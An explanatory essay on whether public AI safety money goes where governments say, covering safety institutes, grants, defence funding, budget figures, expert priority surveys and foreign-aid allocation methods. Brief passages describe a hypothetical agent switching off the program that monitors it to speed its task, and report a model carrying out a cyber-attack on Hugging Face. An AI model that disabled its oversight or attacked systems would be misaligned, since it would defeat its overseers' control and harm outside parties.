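# Does public money for AI safety go where governments say it goes?

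## What governments pay for when they fund AI safety

Since 2023, several governments have set aside public money to study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and how to reduce them. They employ technical staff to test the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they give grants to university researchers. Some of their military and intelligence agencies also pay for related work. Ministers mostly describe the purpose as protecting the public, but the spending can also give the state other advantages, such as knowledge of a rival's technology or more influence in international talks. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these aims determines where the money goes, partly because "safety" and "security" overlap so much in meaning.

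### Safety and security

AI safety research is meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through failure, misuse or misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what its developers and users intended. AI security is protection against deliberate attack or misuse involving AI, such as cyber-attacks, weapons development or the theft of models.

Others draw the lines differently. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) include any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so their definition covers bias, privacy and economic harm as well as catastrophes. They care about the boundary because it affects which researchers are treated as experts and whose concerns are heard, and they expect those effects to be stronger once funding bodies have built the boundary into their own structure. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff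 (2025) define safety as dealing with unintended harm and security as dealing with deliberate attack. They give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, will catch accidental errors, but an eavesdropper can change the message and compute a new checksum. To protect against that, the sender needs a secret key. The two problems need different tools and often different experts, so paying for work on one does not by itself cover the other.

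Three cases show how this works out for AI.

- **Misuse** belongs to both fields. Someone asks a model for help in breaking into a hospital's network. The person means harm, which makes it a security matter, but the model's failure to refuse is a flaw in its own behaviour. Testers try to measure how much extra ability a model gives its user, or "uplift", and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft guide on the subject to public comment.
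- **Misaligned behaviour** is a safety problem with no attacker in it. Picture a software agent that switches off the program monitoring it because the monitoring slows down its task. Nobody broke in, and better passwords would not have helped.
- **Theft of a model** is a security problem. A spy copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, from a developer's servers. The model may behave impeccably throughout. What the thief does with it later may well endanger the public, but the money that prevents the theft goes on locks and guards, and it teaches nobody how to make a model behave.

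An agency's name is a poor guide to which of these a government is paying for. Britain's AI Security Institute lists cyber misuse among its research areas, but also alignment (whether systems behave as intended) and control (how to oversee them if they don't). In November 2026 the institute warned the Prime Minister about losing control of AI. It wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will suffice for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

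### Why public money at all

AI companies are rich and employ many safety researchers, so it is fair to ask why taxpayers should pay for any of this.

One answer is that safety knowledge is a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for others and the producer can't easily exclude people who haven't paid. Suppose a reliable test for hidden sabotage by a model costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $3 million to each of ten developers. Together they would gain $30 million, but no single developer would recover its costs, and each would do best if a competitor paid for the test and published it. The general public would bear much of the harm from a failure but has no part in the decision. Firms will therefore produce less of this knowledge than everyone together would want, though they will still produce a good deal, since a model that follows instructions reliably is a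 better product. The shortfall should be largest for work that improves no product or that might give a reason to delay one.

A finding that one country pays for and publishes helps every other country too, so governments are also tempted to wait for somebody else to pay. A finance minister who counts only national benefits will spend too little, unless the spending also produces something the country can keep for itself. By this reasoning, governments may sometimes fund the public good only because it also serves their strategic interests.

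The other reason for governments to fund testing is that a developer who grades its own model has a commercial reason to pass it. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, suggest that being part of government has probably helped testers negotiate access to leading models, and may have kept their agendas closer to the public interest than an industry-led body would. They also record the worry that closeness to the companies compromises the testers' impartiality. When CAISI, the US testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, its director, Chris Fall, likewise called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding advanced AI. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers frequently hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which no ordinary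 customer would get. In November 2026 the British government made checking by independent experts one of four guardrails that it wants other countries to accept, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

A government tester can be free of the developer's commercial interest and still depend on the developer, or on another government, for access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British testers have no legal power to demand a model and depend on the companies' goodwill. It also recounts that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the companies to withhold new models from Britain until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access returned after 17 days.

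### Three channels for the money

The most visible channel is the AI safety institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models and does or funds research on their risks, whatever its current name. Araujo and colleagues, who studied the British, American and Japanese institutes, describe them as technical bodies with a remit for the safety of advanced systems and no regulatory powers. They can test a model and publish advice, but can't forbid its release. They also do research, help write standards and work with their counterparts abroad.

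The British body is called the AI Security Institute (the "UK institute" below). The American body (the "US center") is on its third name. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* covered the 2025 change. The present name follows an order that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware covered in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

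Ministers generally set an institute's remit and budget, while its directors and technical staff choose the tests, so it matters which ministry the institute belongs to. The UK institute is in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; the US center is in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department; and the Japanese institute is in an agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. All three ministries also have industries to promote. Control can also come from above the ministry. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the Commerce Secretary had, six months earlier, invited two White House officials to co-manage the US center, and that three of the center's senior staff would now move to the White House and report to those two officials.

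Grants to outside researchers split the decision about what to fund among several groups. A public body announces what it wants to fund, researchers propose projects, reviewers judge them, and officials make the awards. The US National Science Foundation works this way, so applicants have some say over the topics, within the limits of the call, but not over the purpose. NSF's *Super Intelligence* presents the foundation's investments as a means to discovery and to "U.S. global leadership and economic competitiveness". Some grants are much more directed, such as the $6 million NIST gave Carnegie Mellon University for a joint center on testing AI. Institutes can make grants too, and the UK institute already does, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather it did not become a research funder, because that could overstretch the technical staff its other work depends on.

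Defence and intelligence programmes are another source of funding, and they were paying for AI research in general long before any safety institute existed. Brundage and Bryson (2016) reported in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* that much of the US government's AI research money came from agencies such as DARPA, which funds ambitious research for the Pentagon, and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence services. A good part of that money paid for general methods that any industry could use, and some went to surveillance and military decision-making. The paper's account is ten years old, covers AI research as a whole and gives no figure for safety.

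Defense funding decisions go up a chain of command and serve a military purpose. The Pentagon's AI office took the name Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, and its head described the mission as ensuring "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. He reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. Defense funding can still be useful for safety, because an army has good reason to want systems that do what they are told. Research to that end could help everyone else too, but only if someone publishes it, since a classified finding loses most of its value as a public good.

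The channels also overlap. The US center's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies may take part in the evaluations, so knowing which office provided the money only partly shows what it paid for.

### Where purpose and interest part

The stated purpose of a programme at a given date is what a founding document, law or call for proposals says the money is for. A strategic interest is a benefit the funding government seeks for itself, such as military advantage, diplomatic influence, industrial growth or electoral support.

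An institute that adds "security" to its name or starts testing Chinese models has not necessarily abandoned safety. Protecting people from AI-assisted attacks is safety work, and a government may also want it for national security. Security can also be suspected of being a cover for regulation. When he renamed the US center in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Araujo and colleagues found that critics disagreed about what the institutes neglected, with some citing national competitiveness and innovation and others citing fairness and bias.

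In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and the US center assessed it. The center had a strategic interest in doing so, since its remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes evaluating "adversary" systems and the state of international competition. But the AI Security Institute in London also tested the model, along with DeepSeek V4-Pro, for its ability to help with cyber-attacks. Both models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The size of the gap indicates how soon anyone will be able to download today's most dangerous capabilities. Because that is useful both to a hospital's security team and to a government worried about its lead over China, you can't tell from the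 test alone which of them it was for.

Diplomatic aims mix just as easily with safety aims. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Britain wants a leading role in assessing AI risks but lacks major AI developers of its own. (Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned.) Good testing serves the public and also helps British officials get into international talks on AI.

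Sometimes a government states the interest openly. In March 2026, NIST listed five focus areas for the US center, among them supporting the adoption of American AI and tracking strategic competition with China (NIST, 2026). NIST did not name misaligned behaviour in any of them. Money spent on those areas would match the purpose stated that month.

So a security motive doesn't by itself show whether spending serves its stated purpose. That purpose conflicts with a government's strategic interest only when the spending that best serves one differs from the spending that best serves the other. In a hypothetical case, a government has £10 million left for the year, and its stated purpose is to reduce the risk of serious harm to the public from advanced AI. It can pay for research on misaligned behaviour or for tests of a rival country's models. An outside panel, which the government did not pick,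 scores each option from 0 to 10 for how far another £10 million would serve the stated purpose. Analysts score the strategic benefit separately.

| Invented situation | Option | Stated purpose | Strategic interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's models in wide use at home, nobody has tested them | Misalignment research | 5 | 2 |
| | Tests of rival's models | 8 | 9 |
| Rival's models rare at home, allies have published thorough tests | Misalignment research | 8 | 2 |
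| | Tests of rival's models | 3 | 7 |

If the rival's models are widely used and untested, interest and purpose are both reasons to buy the tests, so buying them doesn't show which one motivated the government. If the models are rarely used and allies have already tested them, interest is still a reason to buy the tests, but purpose is a reason to fund the research instead. The government's choice is then evidence of which one it put first.

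A funding decision that departs from the panel's assessment of need is evidence, but not proof, that the money isn't going where the government says. Officials may honestly disagree with the panel, or there may have been no misalignment researchers free to hire that year. Such explanations become implausible only when a series of decisions all depart from the panel's scores in the same direction. The scores also need to come from someone other than the funder, because a government that defines need for itself can define it to match whatever it funds. The test doesn't depend on motives, since a government that pays for misalignment research purely to look responsible abroad has still put the money where it said it would.

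### Timeline

- **April 2023:** Foundation Model Taskforce (UK)
- **November 2023:** Bletchley Park summit; AI Safety Institute (UK); AI Safety Institute (US)
- **February 2024:** AI Safety Institute (Japan)
- **February 2025:** AI Security Institute (UK, new name)
- **June 2025:** Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US, new name)
- **September 2026:** "Super Intelligence" order (US)
- **By November 2026:** Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (US, new name)
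- **30 November 2026:** publication of the UK institute's letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham

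## Fixing the stated purpose and counting the money

The £10 million example assumed that everyone knew the purpose, that an outside panel had scored the options, and that nobody disputed how much money there was. These conditions seldom hold for real governments. Before asking whether money follows purpose or interest, you have to settle which purpose you mean and how much money there is, and it's easy to get either wrong.

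### A purpose with a date on it

The stated purpose should come from a document that the government issued before it paid out the money, and the same document should be used throughout. Governments rewrite remits, and a remit rewritten after the money has been paid out can be made to fit the spending.

Suppose a government founds an institute in 2023 to study how people might lose control of advanced AI. In 2025 the managers shift most of the budget to studying cyber-attacks, and in 2026 the minister issues a new remit that puts cyber-attacks first. An auditor using the 2026 remit will conclude that the institute spends its money as it should, while one using the 2023 remit will find that it stopped doing so in 2025. If the minister had changed the remit in 2024, before the money moved, the same spending would have followed an open change of policy, which legislators could have debated at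 the time. Auditors therefore need to check both whether each year's spending matched the purpose in force that year and how far the purpose has moved since the start.

The US center's spending needs to be checked against both its current purpose and its original one. Money spent on NIST's focus areas of March 2026 matches the center's purpose as of that month, but it may not match the purpose the center had when an earlier administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

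Some documents also bind officials more tightly than others. A call for proposals is at least partly binding, unlike a minister's speech. US agencies announce competitive grants in "notices of funding opportunity", which set out what a programme is for, how the agency will judge applications, who may apply and what recipients may not do with the money. Bateyko and Levy (2025) point out in *One Bad NOFO?* that agencies can rarely add rules once the funding has begun, so the notice is their best chance to tie the money to a purpose.

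They describe how the US Department of Housing and Urban Development missed that chance. The department gave public housing officials money to curb crime, which they could spend on things like security cameras. Some officials used the cameras to track their own residents with facial recognition, and searched the recordings for lease violations that would justify evictions. Members of Congress demanded that the department intervene, but it declined because the officials had broken no rules: the programme had banned neither facial recognition nor other uses of the cameras. The department banned automated surveillance in later grants.

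A notice's scoring criteria therefore deserve as close a reading as its opening paragraphs. In one NIST notice, for indoor maps made with lasers, the description told applicants to explain how they would use the lasers safely. The criteria gave points for understanding the programme's goals but didn't mention the standards in the description, so applicants had to work out for themselves how much those standards counted. An agency could likewise mention AI safety in the first line of a notice and give no points for it.

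### Who decides what is needed

Even when the purpose is fixed, an official can, with a little effort, describe almost any technical project as reducing serious harm from AI. So the ranking of projects has to come from outside the funder, like the panel's scores in the £10 million example.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, made what they call the first attempt to get a ranking from outside experts. They listed 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security research, in 20 categories, and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people from universities, companies and civil society did so. Respondents picked the categories they knew about and said how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements on each area:

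- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million more over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The researchers averaged the scores on each statement and multiplied the two averages, so that

promise = mean importance × mean tractability,

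with a maximum of 25. Multiplying punishes lopsided areas. An area with a 5 and a 1 gets 5 points while an area with two 3s gets 9, although both pairs add up to 6.

Research on how abilities emerge as models grow, which would help forecast what later models can do, scored highest (21.25). Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came second (20.22), followed by tests for deception and scheming (20.19), oversight and monitoring of AI agents (19.70) and tests of cyber capabilities (19.13). Six of the top ten areas were about better tests for dangerous capabilities, so by this measure an AI safety institute that mostly tests models is doing useful work.

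The exact order of the areas isn't very reliable. The survey collected 546 assessments for its 105 areas, or about five each, and they were unevenly spread. O'Brien and colleagues dropped every area with two ratings or fewer, but some of those they kept had only three. Three people rated the importance of weapons tests, and their average of 4.67 means that two gave a 5 and one a 4. If the third had also given a 5, the area's promise would have been 21.67 and it would have ranked first. Oversight of agents had nine ratings, so its score is more reliable. The researchers call the results "directional". They also recruited mainly people who had written leading papers in each area, so many respondents were in effect rating their own work. It is therefore unsurprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable.

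The ranking also depends on the $10 million in the second statement. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability with that much funding. Some involved heavy security engineering, such as controlling access to models and securing the supply chain, and others were attempts to understand what goes on inside a model. The ranking gives a government with $10 million to spend a fair reason not to fund those areas, but not a government with several times as much. The researchers recommend larger, longer programmes for the security work.

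In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another panel, of more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society, ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems first for importance. O'Brien and colleagues left policy work out of their survey, so their ranking doesn't show whether money for such a strategy would be well spent. Both panels thought confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect a model while it runs, was important. The security panel ranked it fourth, and the 2025 respondents thought it too expensive to pursue with $10 million.

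Neither panel is perfectly independent. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell the kind of testing and monitoring it recommends. Partly for that reason, the paper went through independent peer review at RAND, a research organisation. Government officials also helped choose its priorities, so it isn't a measure wholly outside the funders' control.

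With several lists to choose from, anyone can find one that makes a given budget look good. The remedy is to choose the list that fits the stated purpose before looking at the spending. It also helps to look for points where separate groups agree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes shared incident reporting among the directions that cut across all its areas, and the security panel ranked incident sharing second in importance. A government that says it wants to reduce AI risk but spends nothing on incident sharing should explain why.

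The measure of need, unlike the stated purpose, should change as the technology does. The 2025 survey closed more than a year before OpenAI disclosed, in July 2026, that one of its models had carried out a cyber-attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A ranking made after that disclosure might look different. But it would be unfair to judge a 2025 budget by what people learned in 2026, so each year's spending should be compared with the best outside measure available when officials decided on it.

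### What counts as money

Government money passes through several stages, and the press reports on all of them. First, an official announces a sum. In the United States, Congress may then authorize it, which permits spending up to a ceiling, and separately appropriate it, which provides the money. Finally, the agency may or may not spend it.

Public funding can fall far short of what was authorized or proposed. Since the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress has appropriated well below the authorized levels for the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and NIST, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI innovation*. The gap between proposals and spending is even larger. Bateyko and Levy note that a national commission proposed in 2021 that non-defence spending on AI research should reach $32 billion by 2026, and that a Senate working group later endorsed the target. The Atlantic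 Council puts federal spending on AI research at around $3.3 billion a year, with hardly any growth over four years. The two figures may not cover the same programmes, but that would not explain such a large difference.

The US center is small, and in 2026 a reader could still find five different figures for it.

- **$10 million** is the appropriation for fiscal 2026. The center got the same in each of the two years before, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports.
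- **About $15 million** is what the center had available for the year by the count in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The center also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pot for upgrading government technology, and spread it over two years, which adds $5 million a year.
- **$20 million** a year is what a bill to put the center on a legal footing would authorize. A House committee approved the bill unanimously, but that is still two steps away from money.
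- **$55 million** is the most that NIST, the center's parent, could spend on AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026.
- **$100 million** a year is roughly what the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need. He offered an amendment for that amount and withdrew it.

The $55 million is the easiest figure to get wrong, because the same law does provide that amount for AI. *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026) splits it into $10 million for the center and $45 million for NIST's other AI research programmes. Crediting the whole sum to the center makes its funding look five and a half times as large as it is. Almeida also describes the $10 million as creating "a new AI Standards and Innovation Center", though the center already existed and its appropriation hadn't changed, so readers could easily mistake a renamed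 budget line for new money.

Growth rates need the same care. MacKenzie, in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, reports that NIST's total rose from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, an increase of almost 60%. Almeida gives practically the same total but calls it a 21% increase, which implies a starting point of about $1.53 billion. The two must have used different figures for the year before. If you want to know whether a government has started to care more about something, you need the same kind of figure for both years.

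Almeida adds that NIST's research allocation was 44% above what the administration had requested. "The government" here was therefore at least two parties, the president and the Congress that approved the larger amount, and it would be a mistake to assume the final sum was what either wanted.

British figures are hard to compare with American ones, mainly because they cover different periods. Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025) lists £240 million for the UK institute in a package of about £2 billion over four years. If the institute's share is spread evenly over the same four years, it receives £60 million a year. Comparing the full £240 million with a single year's American appropriation would then overstate Britain's annual funding fourfold and exaggerate its lead.

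Adding up the items in the package is also risky, because the same money can be counted twice. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, also lists about £1 billion for computing capacity, up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £187 million for digital skills. With the institute's £240 million, that makes nearly £2.7 billion. If the £1 billion for computing already includes the supercomputer, which is a guess, the total is about £1.9 billion, close to the announced figure.

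### One-eighth or one-sixth?

The two best-known comparisons of the institutes' funding seem to contradict each other. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the US center's annual budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer reports that the UK institute has "almost six times" the center's funding.

The two ratios differ mostly because Transformer counts the loan in the American center's funding and the Associated Press does not. The Associated Press puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. That matches £60 million at an exchange rate of around $1.33 to the pound. Transformer puts the center's funding at about $15 million with the loan, and $80 million is 5.3 times that. Transformer's "almost six" would require a British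 budget of a little under $90 million, so it may have used a slightly higher British figure or a different exchange rate.

| Country | Body | Period | Amount | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | US center | Fiscal 2026 | $10 million | Appropriated, one year | FedScoop |
| United States | US center | 2026 | About $15 million | Appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | Transformer |
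| United States | US center | Per year, if the bill passes | $20 million | Proposed authorization | FedScoop |
| United States | NIST, all AI research and measurement | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $55 million | Parent's budget, including the center's $10 million | MacKenzie; Almeida |
| United Kingdom | UK institute | Four-year package, from 2025 | £240 million | Announced, several years | Osborne Clarke |
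| United Kingdom | UK institute | 2026 | About $80 million | One year, worked out from the one-eighth comparison | Associated Press |

The loan counts toward what the center can do this year, since it pays for staff and computers like any other money. But $10 million is the better figure for how much Congress has committed to the center, because a loan runs out and normally has to be repaid. Both ratios also compare somewhat different things, since the UK institute gives grants to outside researchers as well as paying its own staff. According to Transformer, the institute has more than three times as many staff as the center, a smaller gap than the one in funding.

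### Finding the grants

Grants for AI research are harder to count than spending on institutes, which have budgets. The grants are spread over dozens of programmes, many without AI in their names, and official spending records describe them briefly or badly.

Bateyko and Levy got round this by going back to the notices. They collected 40,514 notices from 2009 to 2024 from Grants.gov, the website where federal agencies advertise grants. They left out the defence and intelligence agencies. They searched the full texts for 13 terms from official definitions of AI, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", and got 633 hits. They then read these by hand and removed those where the term appeared only in boilerplate or referred to somebody else's AI. That left 407 notices, about 1% of the total. Some of these mentioned AI in ways that did not appear in the website's short summaries or the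 linked spending records.

Only nine programmes had any review criteria specific to AI or conditions on how recipients could use it, even though some of the grants were for sensitive areas such as law enforcement and health care.

Anyone could use the same method to look for AI safety grants, with some changes. None of the 13 terms separates safety research from AI research in general, and in many of the 407 notices agencies just encourage recipients to use AI for some other goal, so a new search would need terms such as "alignment" or "dangerous capabilities". People would still have to read the hits, since more than a third of Bateyko and Levy's were irrelevant. A notice also shows only what an agency offered. To learn who won and how much they received, you have to trace each notice to its awards. A search without defence and intelligence agencies misses one of the three main channels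 for the money, probably the one where strategic interest matters most.

### What purpose and interest predict

Outsiders can observe five things about a government's funding: the total, the topics it covers, who receives it, when it changes and how much the government discloses. Together they form an allocation pattern. Purpose and interest lead to different expectations for each of the five.

| What to observe | If the stated purpose decides | If strategic interest decides |
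|---|---|---|
| Level | Funding grows when outside measures show more unmet need | Funding grows when the state stands to gain, or stays just high enough for ministers to mention it |
| Topics | Areas that outside experts rank highest, even if other countries benefit as much | Areas whose results the state can keep, sell or use against a rival |
| Recipients | Whoever can do the work best, including foreigners and critics | Domestic industry, security agencies, politically useful regions |
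| Timing | Changes follow new evidence about risk | Changes follow elections, summits, new ministers or a rival's progress |
| Disclosure | The government publishes everything except dangerous details, embarrassing results included | The government publishes what flatters it and withholds what embarrasses it or gives it an edge |

The level of spending is the easiest thing to observe and the hardest to judge, because nobody knows what the right amount would be. One way to approach it is break-even analysis, which means estimating how much good a programme would have to do to pay for itself. Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), a Dutch-language discussion page, summarises a report that applies this method to a major national investment in trustworthy AI, under a range of assumptions about risks,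 benefits and costs.

If an AI accident that costs $10 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $100 million a year. A programme that costs $10 million a year then breaks even if it cuts the risk by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%. If the chance is only one in a thousand, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and the same programme would have to remove the risk entirely to break even. People who disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about the budget, so a low budget alone doesn't prove bad faith, though it can show how little a government is attempting. O'Brien and colleagues asked about funding of $10 million over two years for a single area, or $5 million a year. At that rate, the US center's whole appropriation would cover two of their 105 areas.

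The timing of funding can help show its purpose only if the amount changes. The US center's appropriation stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years while AI systems improved enormously, so it has no jump to match with an accident or an election. That lack of response to new evidence counts slightly against the stated purpose. When funding does jump, the relevant date is that of the decision. Money that arrives in April may come from a decision ministers made the previous summer, before the event that seems to explain it.

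Looking at who receives the money is a good way to test whether a government follows its stated purpose when the best candidate is awkward to fund, such as a foreign team or a persistent critic. If that candidate loses to a weaker proposal, something other than quality may have decided the award, but you need the reviewers' scores to see which proposal was better. You learn nothing from a grant to a domestic laboratory that is also the best in the field, because the government could have chosen it for either reason.

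A careful safety institute has good reasons for some secrecy, since a report that explains exactly how to get a weapons recipe out of a model would do harm. Transformer reports that the Trump administration stopped the US center from publishing its assessments in June 2026, and danger to the public could conceivably explain that. A month earlier, the Commerce Department took down a web page about the center's testing agreements with three companies. It is harder to see how danger to the public would explain that removal, because the agreements contain no recipes, and the department gave no reason.

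A single row of the table is weak evidence, because the same grant might fund both what experts most want and what a rival most fears. The evidence is stronger when several rows support the same conclusion, especially in cases where the government's stated purpose and its interest would lead to different decisions.

### Has the funder moved, or the field?

Each topic's share of funding also has to be corrected for what researchers propose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, an analysis of the US National Science Foundation's funding for trustworthy AI, found that the share for machine learning methods that protect privacy rose from 0.1% to around 5%. Robustness got about 6% a year, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. The share for privacy could have risen without any decision by the foundation to favor it, if many more researchers had started to propose privacy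 projects and the foundation had funded a constant fraction of all proposals.

To tell the difference, you need to know how the whole field changed. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and classified the paper as safety; ethics; reliability and explanation of narrower systems; or general machine learning. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

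Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, fell from 55.9% of safety papers to 32.5%, a drop of 23.4 percentage points. A funder that cut interpretability from half of its safety grants to a quarter over those years would have cut it by only 1.6 points more than the field did, even though it would look as if the funder had turned against the subject, perhaps in favour of something with more military use. A cut from half to a tenth would exceed the field's drop by 16.6 points, and that would be worth asking about.

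Interpretability's share of safety research fell because other kinds of safety research grew faster. The number of interpretability papers still rose, from roughly 20 in 2020 to more than 400 in 2025, based on Silva's percentages. The 2020 share is also an unreliable baseline, since there were so few papers that a handful more or fewer would have moved it by several points.

Silva calls the definitions the study's main design decision. Under them, a paper on explaining a narrow medical system counts as reliability, not safety. A funder that counts such work as interpretability would have to sort its grants by the same definitions before comparing its own share with Silva's.

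Subtracting the field's trend can also correct too much. Large funders help shape the field, so if a government has pushed researchers out of a subject, the trend will include part of that effect, and subtracting the trend will hide that part. Comparing with papers from countries where that government funds little would help. Allowing for delay would also help, because a 2025 paper may come from a grant awarded in 2022.

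A government could match the field's mix of topics and still fail to meet the need, by neglecting whatever the field neglects. Silva argues that safety research as a whole overlooks harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers in the count names Black or African-diaspora communities, and only 11% mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

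## Testing need against interest: the evidence from foreign aid

Since the 1970s, researchers have been checking whether foreign aid goes where governments say it goes. They face a problem similar to the one with AI safety money. Donor governments say aid is for development, but it can also win them votes at the United Nations, export orders and loyal allies. Aid researchers have more data to work with, since a big donor chooses among more than a hundred possible recipients every year and the American records go back to 1946.

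### The regression

Milner and Tingley's survey, *Introduction to the Geopolitics of Foreign Aid*, traces the usual method to McKinlay and Little, who reasoned in 1978 that the characteristics of the countries receiving aid would reveal what the donor wanted from it. Today's version is a regression, a statistical procedure that estimates how aid varies with one characteristic of a country while the others stay the same:

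ln(aid) = a + b × need + c × policy + d × interest + error

Aid is the money a donor commits to one country in one year. Because the equation uses its natural logarithm (ln), the coefficients b, c and d describe proportional changes in aid rather than dollar amounts. The constant a sets the starting level, and the error is what the other terms don't explain. Most studies also include population, since small countries tend to get more aid per head.

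| Term | Typical measures | What a coefficient above zero would show |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Poverty, infant deaths | Among countries with similar policies and equal value to the donor, needier ones get more |
| Policy | Economic growth, democracy, human rights | The donor rewards governments that seem likely to use money well |
| Interest | Trade with the donor, voting with it at the UN, colonial past | Among equally poor and equally well-run countries, the donor favours those useful to it |

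If a donor gave aid strictly for development, b would be well above zero and d would be near zero. In practice both are usually above zero, so most of the debate is about their relative size.

The effects of need and self-interest on aid are hard to compare because they are measured in different units. Hoeffler and Outram (2008), in *Need, Merit or Self-Interest*, found that a country whose income per person is 1% lower gets about 1% more aid from the average donor, or three cents per person. They also found that a country voting with the United States 17% of the time gets about 8.7% more American aid than one voting with it 16% of the time. One percentage point of votes and 1% of income are not comparable amounts, so these results don't show that votes matter nearly nine times as much as poverty.

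### Why need and interest belong in the same equation

Many early studies ran one regression with only the need terms and another with only the interest terms. Maizels and Nissanke (1984) used this method to conclude that American, British, French, German and Japanese aid served only the donors' interests. McGillivray's *Modelling Aid Allocation* (2003) explains why separate regressions can't support such a conclusion.

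Suppose a donor gives every country $2 per person, plus $4 if the country is poor and $8 if it is an ally. Suppose also that most of the allies are better off.

| Invented example | Allies | Not allies | Average aid per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10 countries at $14 | 30 countries at $6 | $8 |
| Better off | 30 countries at $10 | 10 countries at $2 | $8 |

Poor countries get $4 more than better-off ones in both columns. But a researcher who leaves alliances out sees only the averages on the right, $8 and $8, and concludes that poverty makes no difference. If the researcher leaves poverty out instead, allies average $11 and the others $5, so an alliance seems to be worth $6 when it is worth $8.

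McGillivray tried this on American aid to 96 developing countries in 1980. Separate regressions gave the familiar result that need didn't matter. A better model showed that poorer countries did get more aid, and that need and interest each had an effect.

Besides combining the terms, McGillivray had to account for the 20 of 96 countries that received nothing. A donor can't give less than zero, so a country that narrowly missed out and one that the donor would never consider both appear as zero. An ordinary regression gives distorted estimates whether these zeros are kept or dropped. McGillivray used a Tobit model, which treats each zero as a hidden value at or below zero. Without it, even the combined regression missed the joint effect of need. His test makes the older claims of pure self-interest hard to rely on, but it covers one donor in one year, so it doesn't show that Cold War aid was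 mostly generous.

### How much interest counts

The best-known study of this question is Alesina and Dollar's *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (2000). They found that colonial past and political alliances were major determinants of aid, and that aid was strongly linked to voting with the donor at the UN. Countries that became more democratic also received more aid, other things being equal, and donors differed considerably. The colonial pattern also appears in simple shares of aid. Hoeffler and Outram calculated that between 1980 and 2004 Britain sent 71% of its bilateral aid (aid given by one government to another) to former colonies, and France sent 51%.

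People often overstate the study's conclusion. In the abstract of their 1998 working paper, Alesina and Dollar wrote that political and strategic considerations dictated aid "much more than" the recipients' needs and policies. They changed this to "as much" in the published abstract. Milner and Tingley nevertheless summarise the study as showing that donors give where they have interests rather than where countries need aid or could use it well. Claims about the relative size of these influences should rely on the published wording.

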